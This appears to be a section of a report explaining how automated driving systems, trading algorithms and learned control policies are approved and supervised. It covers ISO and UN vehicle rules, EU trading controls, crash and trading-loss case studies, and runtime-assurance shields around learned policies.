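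MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that manufacturers did not get the single route through the device regulation that the trade association had wanted in addition to a delay. Instead, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows the Commission to limit AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. It also narrows the definition of "safety component" to AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. That could exempt a network that only saves a pump's battery, but probably not a dosing network sold as a device in its own right.

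## How are written and learned driving systems approved?

A trial of insulin controllers can measure time in range within weeks, but fatal road crashes are too rare to measure in a trial. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the 3/*n* rule, a new driving system would need about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is lower. A large robotaxi fleet can cover that distance in a year or two, but its software changes many times in that period, and strictly speaking the miles are evidence only about the version that drove them. Anyone approving a car before sale therefore has to rely on other evidence.

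### Broken parts, working parts and training data

Carmakers organise much of that evidence around standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The oldest is ISO 26262, from 2011, which deals with malfunctions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity (1 to 3), how often the car is in the situation (exposure, 1 to 4) and how hard it is for people to avoid the harm (difficulty of control, 1 to 3). The standard combines these ratings in a table that gives the same result as adding them. A total of 10 gives Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D, the strictest, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A.

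Unintended hard braking on a motorway scores 3 + 4 + 3, so software that could cause it needs level D. An equally dangerous fault in a situation with an exposure of 2 needs level B. For level D, the standard highly recommends MC/DC, the coverage measure that a single test of a network can satisfy.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) lists ambiguous sensor readings, uncertain planning and foreseeable misuse among them. The standard also matters for hand-written policies. For example, a car that follows the 1.4-second braking rule at 100 km/h will hit a stationary obstacle even if every component works. This involves no fault under ISO 26262, but the rule is inadequate for that speed under ISO 21448.

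ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it focuses on machine learning and describes properties that a developer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that developers derive requirements for the AI component from several sources, including a definition of its possible inputs and any weaknesses that appear in use.

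| Standard | A hazard it covers in a braking system |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A memory fault deletes a pedestrian that the camera had detected |
| ISO 21448 | Low sun hides the pedestrian from a camera that works as designed |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The network misses people in wheelchairs because it trained on few of them |

The categories overlap, since the missed wheelchair is also a hazard without a fault. ISO 26262 still applies when the policy is learned, because the network runs on chips and code that can fail. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that estimates a battery's charge, and ISO 26262 to the conventional parts of the system.

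### Approval before sale, or recall after it

These standards are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes them binding. In Europe, Japan and many other places, a carmaker needs type approval, which means a government authority examines a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Countries that participate in a 1958 UN agreement recognise one another's approvals.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards, tests some cars after they go on sale, and can order a recall if it finds a defect. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, notes that the law requires the standards to be objective and measurable. In the test for electronic stability control, for example, a machine turns the steering wheel sharply one way and then the other while the car travels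 at about 80 km/h. One second after the steering ends, the car must be turning at no more than 35% of its peak rate. The test works equally well for hand-written and learned controllers.

US federal standards include no test for a complete automated driver, so a company can put a learned driving system on the road without federal approval of its software if the vehicle meets the ordinary standards and the state allows it. Many of those standards still specify tests and hardware suited to the 1970s or 1980s, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). NHTSA mostly learns of problems from complaints and from the crash reports it has required since 2021.

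For example, NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo robotaxi passed a stopped school bus. In December, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles, which meant updating their software. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further violations after the update. Type approval doesn't guarantee that a fix works either, but it lets an authority ask for evidence before the new version reaches the road.

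### Two reviews of Toyota's throttle code

Expert reviewers disagreed about whether Toyota's throttle software was dangerous, even though it was hand-written. In 2009 and 2010, Toyota recalled millions of cars because accelerator pedals could stick or catch on floor mats. Some drivers reported sudden acceleration that neither problem seemed to explain, and some people suspected the program that opens the throttle according to the pedal's position. NHTSA had little software expertise, so it asked NASA to investigate.

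NASA's engineers spent about ten months on the work and examined more than 280,000 lines of code. They ran tools that scan source code for common errors, built models of parts of the program to search for dangerous states, and exposed cars to electromagnetic interference. In February 2011 they reported finding no electronic fault likely to cause the large throttle openings that drivers described. They added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur".

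The second review was for a lawsuit over a 2005 Camry that crashed in Oklahoma in 2007, killing a passenger. Michael Barr, an expert in embedded software, and his team studied the source code for about 18 months in a guarded room. They found more than 10,000 global variables, which any part of the program can change, and a throttle function that was too complex to maintain safely by a common measure. The main computer's memory also lacked an error-correcting feature that NASA had thought it had.

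Barr's central finding was that a single corrupted bit in memory could stop one part of the program, which the court called Task X. Task X calculated the throttle opening and also ran many of the checks meant to catch a bad one, so stopping it would leave the throttle where it was and disable those checks at the same time. Engineers deliberately corrupted the memory in real cars and found that a backup might not react until the driver's foot came off the brake. In October 2013 the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million. Toyota rejected the theory but settled before the jury could set punitive damages.

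The two reviews conflict less than the headlines about them did. NASA found no likely cause after a long search but could not rule one out, especially where its information was wrong. Barr could show that a dangerous failure was possible, but not that it had happened in Oklahoma, because a stopped task left no fault code. A civil jury only had to decide what was more likely than not.

Readable code therefore helped much less than one might expect, though it let Barr identify a specific mechanism, reproduce it and suggest remedies, such as running the checks on a separate processor. An auditor looking for a dangerous response in a network's weights has no equivalent of Task X to find. But the computer running the network could still have a task like Task X, so replacing the hand-written policy with a network would not have removed this hazard.

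### From a formula to an argument

The first international rules for a car that drives while its driver looks away were UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping. It took effect in 2021 for motorway traffic up to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h. Many of its requirements are numerical. If a slower car cuts in ahead, the system must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > *v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

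where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term assumes braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allow for a delay before the brakes take full effect. A car travelling at 60 km/h that meets one cutting in at 20 km/h has a closing speed of 11.1 m/s, so the limit is 1.28 seconds, or a gap of about 14 metres. The rule applies only if the other car was visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

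A test team can check this on a track with a dummy car, without knowing anything about the software. Guidance attached to the regulation also describes a competent and careful driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, has proposed a broader set of formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. But city driving involves far more kinds of situation than motorway driving, and regulators have not tried to write a formula for each.

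A UN vehicle forum adopted Regulation No. 185, on automated driving, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A co-chair explained that the regulation relies less on strict tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case and monitoring in service, as recorded in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks UN vehicle rules. The safety management system is the company's set of procedures for finding and controlling risks, and the approval authority audits it.

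The regulation is not in force yet. The legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that it was expected to take effect about a month after adoption. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, is a template for countries outside the 1958 agreement, such as the United States and China.

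Both texts require an automated driver to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human. The older guidance turned the same phrase into reaction times, but now the manufacturer has to explain what it means for its system. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers can compare the system with crash data from human drivers or with a model of good driving behaviour, and no approach has priority. Crash data for ordinary drivers include people who were drunk or asleep, so matching the average is a lower standard than matching a careful driver.

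Manufacturers must support the safety case with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Authorities also audit whether the manufacturers' chosen scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Once the cars are in use, manufacturers must monitor them and report serious events.

Monitoring can detect warning signs before anyone is hurt. In a paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the European Commission tested possible signs on a data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. The recordings came from human drivers, so a learned driver that fails in other ways might not produce the same warning signs.

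### What the new rules require of learned components

The global text aims to be technology-neutral, so manufacturers must make the same safety case for a neural network as for hand-written rules. However, it does not specify what evidence about training data or retraining is sufficient. Manufacturers can use ISO/PAS 8800 to fill this gap, and the approval authority must then judge whether they have done so adequately.

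The UN is stricter about updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a paper for the UN's vehicle forum, regulated safety systems do not learn while driving. Retraining creates a new version, which the manufacturer must validate and have reassessed before installing it under Regulation 156, the UN's rules on software updates. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that earlier forum guidance recommended against AI updates that significantly change a certified function without renewed certification.

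It is hard to decide whether retraining has changed a network significantly. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed auditing how a company manages its AI, including its data, testing and control of changes, partly to avoid a new approval for each updated model. This would save a great deal of work, but it would also make approval depend more on the company's process than on the network it produces.

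Each vehicle must also carry a data storage system for automated driving. Under recommendations summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, this recorder should log the time whenever the driving system switches on or off, the car leaves its operational design domain, or a fallback begins. After a trigger such as a collision, it should also keep a continuous record of the car's movements and some sensor information. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the experts on recorders agreed to make camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it.

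### Separate modules or one network

How useful those recordings are depends on the software's design. In a modular system, one program finds objects and traffic lights, another predicts how other road users will move, a third plans a path and a fourth controls the steering and brakes. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, the planning module for traffic lights receives the light's colour from the perception software and adds a stop to the planned path if the light is red. An auditor can measure how often the perception software gets the colour wrong and separately read the code that makes the car stop.

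An end-to-end system is a network trained to turn camera images into driving commands or a planned path. Nvidia demonstrated an early version in 2016, which had about 250,000 adjustable numbers and learned to steer from roughly 72 hours of human driving. Tesla adopted the approach for city streets in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. It said that one network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of written code, so an auditor can no longer look up any rule for red lights that those lines contained.

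An end-to-end network can learn to use cues that a modular system might discard. For example, a modular system might pass a pedestrian to its planner as a position, a speed and a label, and leave out the glance over the shoulder that a human driver would notice. In a paper for the UN group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan also mentions as advantages flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on detailed maps, which lowers costs.

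Many current systems combine the two designs. Waymo said in December 2025 that it trains its model as a whole, but the model still produces explicit lists of objects and road features, which Waymo uses to check the planned path. Other companies run a learned driver alongside a rule-based one. An auditor can compare explicit outputs with what was actually on the road, but the learned planner may also use information that those outputs leave out.

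### What investigators can recover after a crash

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a modular system with detailed logs, and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed its decisions almost second by second. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software, which was not designed to allow for pedestrians outside crossings, then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road.

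Uber's software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and a written rule then delayed its response by one second. Uber had added the delay to prevent unnecessary hard braking. Investigators could use the logs to distinguish the perception mistakes from the written decisions that made them worse, and Uber could change each of those decisions.

A more recent case involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which uses an end-to-end network. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas with the system after 58 reports of traffic violations. In six of these reports, a car went through a red light and then crashed. Because the driver has to supervise the system, countries that follow the UN rules would regulate such a system under the driver-assistance rules in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), not under Regulation 185.

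After a crash like these, an investigator with the car's data can determine the colour of the light, the car's speed, whether the system was on, which version it was running and what the driver did. Explaining why the car kept going is harder. Some owners complained that the screen had shown the wrong colour. In Autoware, a wrong colour in the log would suggest a fault in perception, and a correct one would suggest a fault in the planning code. An end-to-end network may produce the screen image as a separate output, so even if the screen correctly showed red, the part controlling the brakes may not have used that information.

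An investigator could also make small changes to the recording and replay it through the same version of the network. If editing out a green light for the neighbouring lane makes the car stop, that light probably caused the mistake. But this needs the manufacturer's cooperation and a nearly complete recording. Eight cameras with five megapixels each, at 30 frames per second and one byte per pixel, produce about 17 gigabytes in 14 seconds. A recorder might instead store heavily compressed images, which would show a person what happened but might not reproduce the network's decision. Japan's paper lists reproducibility and finding root causes after accidents among its concerns about end-to-end systems.

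The remedy is also harder to verify. Several of the Tesla incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA noted that Tesla had taken action to fix the problem there. If Tesla did this by retraining the network, someone would have to test similar junctions to find out whether the fix works there too.

### When the manufacturer writes the argument

Critics worry about safety cases because the manufacturer chooses the claims, the benchmark and most of the evidence. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent assessment. The carmakers' association also objected, but it argued that rules about a company's internal processes don't set a minimum level of safety and depend on the judgment of whoever applies them. It added that outside reviewers don't remove this subjectivity.

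An earlier aviation accident partly supports the critics. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. They left about 40% of the hazards open and missed the one that probably caused the fire.

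Defenders of safety cases can answer that fixed tests have a similar weakness, and that learning makes it worse. A manufacturer can train a network on the published scenarios until it passes, but passing would then be little evidence of how the network drives in other situations. With a safety case, the manufacturer has to explain why its tests represent real traffic, and an authority can dispute the explanation or run its own tests. Some researchers want safety cases to include counterarguments. Assurance 2.0, for example, requires developers to list the reasons a claim might be false and address each one.

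This answer is convincing only if someone outside the company has the access and skill to challenge the argument. Under Regulation 185, the authority can refuse approval. In the United States, no federal rule requires a safety case for automated driving, and NHTSA is only updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027. In October 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out that even the UN text lacks provisions for assessing some of its requirements.

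Rules can also combine an argument with prescribed behaviour. China published a mandatory standard in July 2026 that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. A Chinese representative had told the UN group that the country's rules would build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The Chinese standard specifies, for example, how a car must try to reach the roadside if the person on standby doesn't take over. At the UN, Japan has proposed listing the problems specific to end-to-end systems before deciding whether they need their own requirements. Final drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

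## How are trading algorithms supervised?

In Europe, no regulator has to approve a trading algorithm before a firm uses it, whereas an authority has to approve a new type of car before anyone can sell it. Financial regulators instead make the firm responsible for testing the algorithm, limiting what it can do, monitoring it while it trades and stopping it if something goes wrong. These duties are largely the same for a ten-line rule and a neural network.

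Some trading algorithms decide what to buy or sell. Others carry out a decision, for example by splitting a large "parent" order into small "child" orders to move the price less. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception nowadays.

### Test, limit, watch and stop

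The main EU law is the second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II). Its Article 17 requires firms to have resilient systems, trading limits and controls that prevent erroneous orders. A firm must tell its national authority that it trades by algorithm, and the authority can then ask for a description of its strategies, limits and tests. In the Netherlands, firms have to send this notice only when they start or stop algorithmic trading on a Dutch market, according to *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026), published by the Dutch markets regulator, AFM. An authority may therefore know nothing about a particular algorithm unless it asks.

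The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, requires a firm, before deploying an algorithm, to test it separately from its live trading systems and check that it communicates properly with the exchange. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise the deployment. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and the number of markets it uses.

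During trading, both the responsible trader and independent risk staff must monitor the algorithm, and automatic alerts must follow within five seconds of a problem. The firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. It must also review its systems and write a validation report once a year. The annual stress tests use twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

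RTS 6 requires the firm's methods to ensure that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner", but it doesn't prescribe how to show this. It has no equivalent of aviation's assurance levels or structural coverage. A learned policy can therefore comply more easily than it could in aviation, but the requirement is also vaguer. A network's developers may have written down only a training target, which leaves the testers to decide what counts as unintended.

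The testing rules don't cover algorithms that only suggest trades for a person to carry out by hand. This exemption is similar to the lighter treatment of braking policies that only warn the driver, and it has the same weakness if people follow the suggestions without checking them.

In the United States, the main rule is the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. It applies to the broker whose connection carries orders to the exchange. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires the broker's controls to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial limits, even if a customer's algorithm makes the trading decisions. The broker's chief executive must certify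 every year that the controls comply with the rule.

A broker can apply such limits to an algorithm it has never seen. The rule doesn't require anyone to test how the algorithm makes decisions, but FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, has published separate guidance on supervising algorithms. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page, people at brokers who design or significantly modify trading algorithms must also register.

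### One order through five controls

RTS 6 requires five pre-trade controls, which are automatic limits that apply before an order reaches the market. Suppose a share trades at €50 and a policy outputs an instruction to buy 6,000 shares at up to €50.40 each. An execution algorithm splits the purchase into 12 child orders of 500 shares each. The limits below are invented, since each firm sets its own.

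| Control | What it limits | Firm's limit | This order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Distance from the market price | €48.50 to €51.50 | €50.40 |
| Maximum order value | Money in one order | €500,000 | €302,400 |
| Maximum order volume | Shares in one order | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Maximum message limit | New orders, changes and cancellations | 100 per second | 12 in total |
| Repeated execution throttle | Repetitions before the system switches itself off | 20 child orders per parent | 12 |

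The order passes all five. If the policy had mistakenly generated an order for 60,000 shares, worth about €3 million, it would have exceeded the limits on value and volume. These limits are hard blocks, which a trader can't override. ESMA adds that traders must not be able to get round them by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. In exceptional cases a firm can still submit a blocked order, but only after its risk managers have checked it and a designated person has authorised it.

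A soft block has a lower threshold and gives a warning that the trader can override. If this firm had one at €300,000, the order for 6,000 shares would trigger it. ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks but doesn't consider them mandatory. It also recommends requiring the trader to do something active to continue, such as entering the quantity again.

Limits on individual child orders would not be enough, because each order is worth about €25,000, far below the firm's maximum. If the execution algorithm failed to record that the exchange had filled the first 12, it would keep buying. A limit on the running total would stop it at 6,000 shares; without one, the throttle would stop it after 20 child orders, at 10,000 shares. ESMA expects firms to limit the parent order, each child order and the running total of child orders.

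The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, from the UK financial regulator's handbook, requires exchanges to apply price collars and maximum order values and volumes, in addition to firms' own limits. A firm can't rely on the exchange's controls instead of its own.

None of these controls checks whether a trade is good or bad. A policy that repeatedly bought 6,000 shares at €50.40 and sold them at €50.00 would lose €2,400 each time without breaching any limit in the table. RTS 6 therefore also requires limits on market and credit risk, and continuous monitoring of the firm's exposure. Learned algorithms might also collude while each stays within its limits.

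### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of hand-written code. The New York Stock Exchange was launching a programme for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had updated the router that split parent orders into child orders. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (Feldman) explains that a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers and that nobody checked.

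The update reused a switch that had once activated a function Knight stopped using in 2003. On seven servers the switch now activated the new code, but on the eighth it still activated the old function. That function had originally stopped sending child orders when a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 without retesting the old function, so the eighth server kept sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

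The 212 parent orders led to about 4 million trades. Advisor.ca reports that these involved more than 397 million shares, and that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too.

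Knight could have prevented most of the loss by enforcing a limit it already had. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders. The account ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost about 7% of the combined $6.65 billion. The same percentage loss on $2 million would have been about $140,000.

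In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC found that the firm lacked an adequate written description of its controls and had responded too narrowly to earlier incidents. Its chief executive's 2012 certificate did not state that the controls complied with the market access rule.

The old function resembled the forgotten debugging switch that aviation engineers look for with structural coverage analysis. Trading rules didn't require that analysis, but an auditor could have found the main weakness without reading the router's code, by asking what would stop the orders if the router was wrong. The same question would have exposed the Therac-25's missing safety circuits.

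### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a $58 million basket of shares. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value, creating a $444 billion order. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), published their findings two years later.

Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended, went to an execution algorithm that spreads sales over the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Citigroup lost about $48 million, and the regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

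Before sending the order, the trader had seen a pop-up warning that listed 711 messages. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss all the messages without reading them. The FCA criticised the lack of a hard block that would have rejected the whole basket. The execution algorithm's slow pace probably prevented more damage than the warnings did, because it had sold less than 1% of what it had received when the trader intervened.

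The sales coincided with a brief, sharp fall in some European share indices. After what ESMA calls the 2022 flash crash in the Nordics, ESMA and the national authorities examined how firms across the EU used pre-trade controls. They found in 2024 that most firms had built these controls into their trading, but practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA's advice to make traders actively confirm a soft block addresses the weakness in Citigroup's pop-up.

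Poorly chosen limits are a problem in the United States too. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, FINRA found firms that had set unreasonable capital and credit thresholds without documenting why they considered them reasonable. A limit of $500 million is easy for an auditor to read, but it provides little protection to a firm that normally places orders of $50,000.

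### When the algorithm is learned

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, and the EU's AI Act does not currently classify AI-based trading as high-risk. Supervisors therefore have to apply the general trading rules to learned policies. ESMA explained how in a non-binding briefing in February 2026.

ESMA reports that some firms use neural networks, reinforcement learning or generative AI to produce trading signals, such as a prediction that a price will rise. A conventional algorithm then turns the signals into orders, often without human intervention. ESMA expects these firms to consider the full range of possible signals when they set their pre-trade controls. A hand-written formula may only produce signals between −1 and 1, but a network without a cap on its output might produce a signal of 40 in unfamiliar conditions. The conventional algorithm could then place a huge order.

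Firms must retest an algorithm after any material change. ESMA says it would be good practice to consider retesting after retraining or modifying a machine learning component, which is weaker than requiring a full set of tests after every retraining. Firms must also record each material change, when they made it, and who made and approved it.

ESMA also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm adjusts its network every night, and each adjustment makes the average order 1% larger. After 250 trading days, the orders would be about twelve times as large (1.01²⁵⁰ ≈ 12). To catch this, the firm would have to compare each version with the last one it fully tested, not only with the previous day's.

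RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes that algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain adequately how AI affects the algorithms' decisions, but it doesn't define an adequate explanation. A firm could say that its network tends to buy after large institutional orders. That explanation might satisfy RTS 6, but an auditor couldn't use it to predict what the network will do tomorrow.

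The AFM expects trading algorithms to be auditable as well as explainable. In April 2026 it announced that it would ask some firms and banks in the third quarter for their annual validation reports, with AI as one of its priorities. The AFM can then challenge a firm's own assessment, but only after the algorithm has been trading.

The United Kingdom kept RTS 6 when it left the EU, and the FCA includes the text in its handbook. The UK version also applies to learned algorithms without mentioning them. The PRA's principles on managing model risk, which have applied to larger banks since May 2024, cover machine learning too. The PRA expects these banks to keep an inventory of their models and to have people independent of the developers validate them.

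Most US guidance on AI covers more than trading. Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes a new section on generative AI, in which FINRA expects firms to check their legal obligations before using it and to monitor its outputs. FINRA adds that autonomous agents may need new kinds of oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting which systems they can reach. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, advised firms in December 2024 that existing rules apply to their use of AI. The market access rule applies in the same way whether a formula or a neural network produced the order.

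### Why regulators accept policies they can't read

Regulators can worry less about how a trading policy works internally because a firm can limit its possible financial losses in advance. If an algorithm may hold at most €1 million of shares, has not borrowed to buy them and never sells shares it doesn't own, it cannot lose more than €1 million on that position. An auditor can verify this without knowing anything about the algorithm. No equally simple limit exists for a flight controller, because the same small movement of the controls can be harmless at altitude and fatal near the ground.

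A position limit doesn't cap the total loss, since an algorithm can lose a little on each of thousands of positions in succession. It also protects the firm better than anyone else. Other investors who sold during the Nordic flash crash may have received poor prices even though they had nothing to do with Citigroup. Regulators therefore can't let a firm set its limits based only on how much risk it is willing to take.

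Trading also leaves unusually good records. Firms that use high-frequency algorithms must record every order, with the time given to the microsecond (a millionth of a second), and keep the record for five years. The record includes a code for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. Newer EU clock rules, in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), require timestamps to a tenth of a microsecond and clocks within 100 microseconds of official time. Two firms' clocks can therefore differ by up to 200 microseconds, so investigators can't always tell from the timestamps which firm acted first.

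These records show what an algorithm did, but the order format has no field for a network's weights or for all the data the network received. Investigators can replay a decision only if the firm has kept both. Replay is more practical here than for a car with eight cameras, because market data are numbers that exchanges and firms already store.

A firm can usually stop a trading algorithm without immediate physical danger, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying and a patient still needs insulin. Stopping can still harm other traders or the firm itself. If many market makers, which continuously offer to buy and sell, withdraw at once, trading becomes harder for everyone else, and MiFID II requires them to keep quoting for an agreed share of the day except in exceptional circumstances. The kill functionality cancels only orders that the exchange has not yet filled. When Knight finally stopped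 its router, it still had to get rid of billions of dollars of positions it had never intended to take.

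## How does a shield around a learned policy work?

A shield replaces any action of the learned policy that would leave the system unable to avoid an accident. This gives a car or an aircraft the kind of limit it needs, one that changes with the situation, whereas a limit on a trading algorithm's positions can stay fixed.

Many times a second, sensors report the state and the policy proposes an action. A monitor checks whether that action is safe. A switch then passes on either the proposed action or one from a fallback controller, which is simple, trusted and designed only to keep the system safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain that engineers can design the monitor, switch and fallback controller without knowing how the policy works. The policy could be a neural network, a written program or a person.

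### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and others developed in the late 1990s. Sha illustrated it with a fast sorting program that may contain bugs. The system checks whether the program's output is in order and contains the same items as the original list. If not, it sorts the list again with a slow method that is simple enough to prove correct, so the final list is always right. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

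Control is harder than sorting because a system can discard a badly sorted list and start again, but a car can't undo driving too close to a wall. The monitor therefore has to reject a bad action before its effects become irreversible.

ASTM International, a standards body, published the idea as an aviation practice, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) covers any function that lacks the usual evidence, such as that required by DO-178C, and is aimed mainly at drones. It requires the monitor, the switch, the fallback controller (which ASTM calls a recovery function) and an input manager that checks the data the other three use.

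| Part | Main demands |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Filter out invalid data, check all data for consistency, report the accuracy and delay of its outputs |
| Monitor | Run continuously, detect that the aircraft is about to leave its safe state, select exactly one source of commands |
| Switch | Obey only the monitor, always pass on commands from exactly one source |
| Fallback controller | Use only checked data, have a command ready when selected, keep the aircraft within its bounds |

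The sensor comparison in Boeing's revised MCAS is the sort of check that ASTM expects of an input manager.

The designer must also set bounds that the aircraft may never cross, and a threshold inside them at which the fallback takes over. The gap between the two has to allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. ASTM allows the shield to operate only where the monitor can detect trouble and a fallback can deal with it. If engineers have verified a drone's monitor at all speeds but its recovery manoeuvre only below 30 m/s, the drone has to stay below 30 m/s. ASTM also recommends an acceptable rate of false alarms, and warns designers not to use a shield to make up for a badly designed policy.

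These parts need as much evidence as the function they protect. In an example from *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, a function requires level A, so its shield must meet level A too. According to *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, by Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, most of the certification burden falls on the monitor and the decision logic. That is an advantage only if both are much simpler than the policy.

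ASTM leaves it to the designer to calculate the threshold, which is the most difficult part.

### The safe set

A shield allows an action only if the next state is in the safe set, which contains only the states from which some sequence of actions can avoid failure forever. A state can break no rule at the moment and still be unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing.

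Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s², and the shield checks it every 0.1 seconds. Stopping from speed *v* takes *v*²/(2 × 5) = *v*²/10 metres, which is 22.5 metres at 15 m/s. The safe set is every combination of speed and distance from the obstacle where the distance is at least *v*²/10 metres.

| Distance now | Proposed action | Distance after 0.1 s | Distance then needed to stop | Shield's response |
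|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.0 m | Hold speed | 23.5 m | 22.5 m | Allow |
| 23.5 m | Hold speed | 22.0 m | 22.5 m | Brake at 5 m/s² instead |
| 23.5 m | Brake at 2 m/s² | 22.01 m | 21.90 m | Allow |

If the shield keeps braking from 23.5 metres, the car stops one metre short of the obstacle.

Checking a tenth of a second ahead is enough to prevent a collision at any later time. Under full braking, the distance to the obstacle and the distance needed to stop shrink by the same amount, so a car in the safe set stays there. The shield allows any other action only if it also leaves the car in the safe set, so the same argument applies at every later step. A shield that checked only whether the car would hit the obstacle within the next tenth of a second would not intervene until the car was one metre away, and the car would hit it at over 14 m/s.

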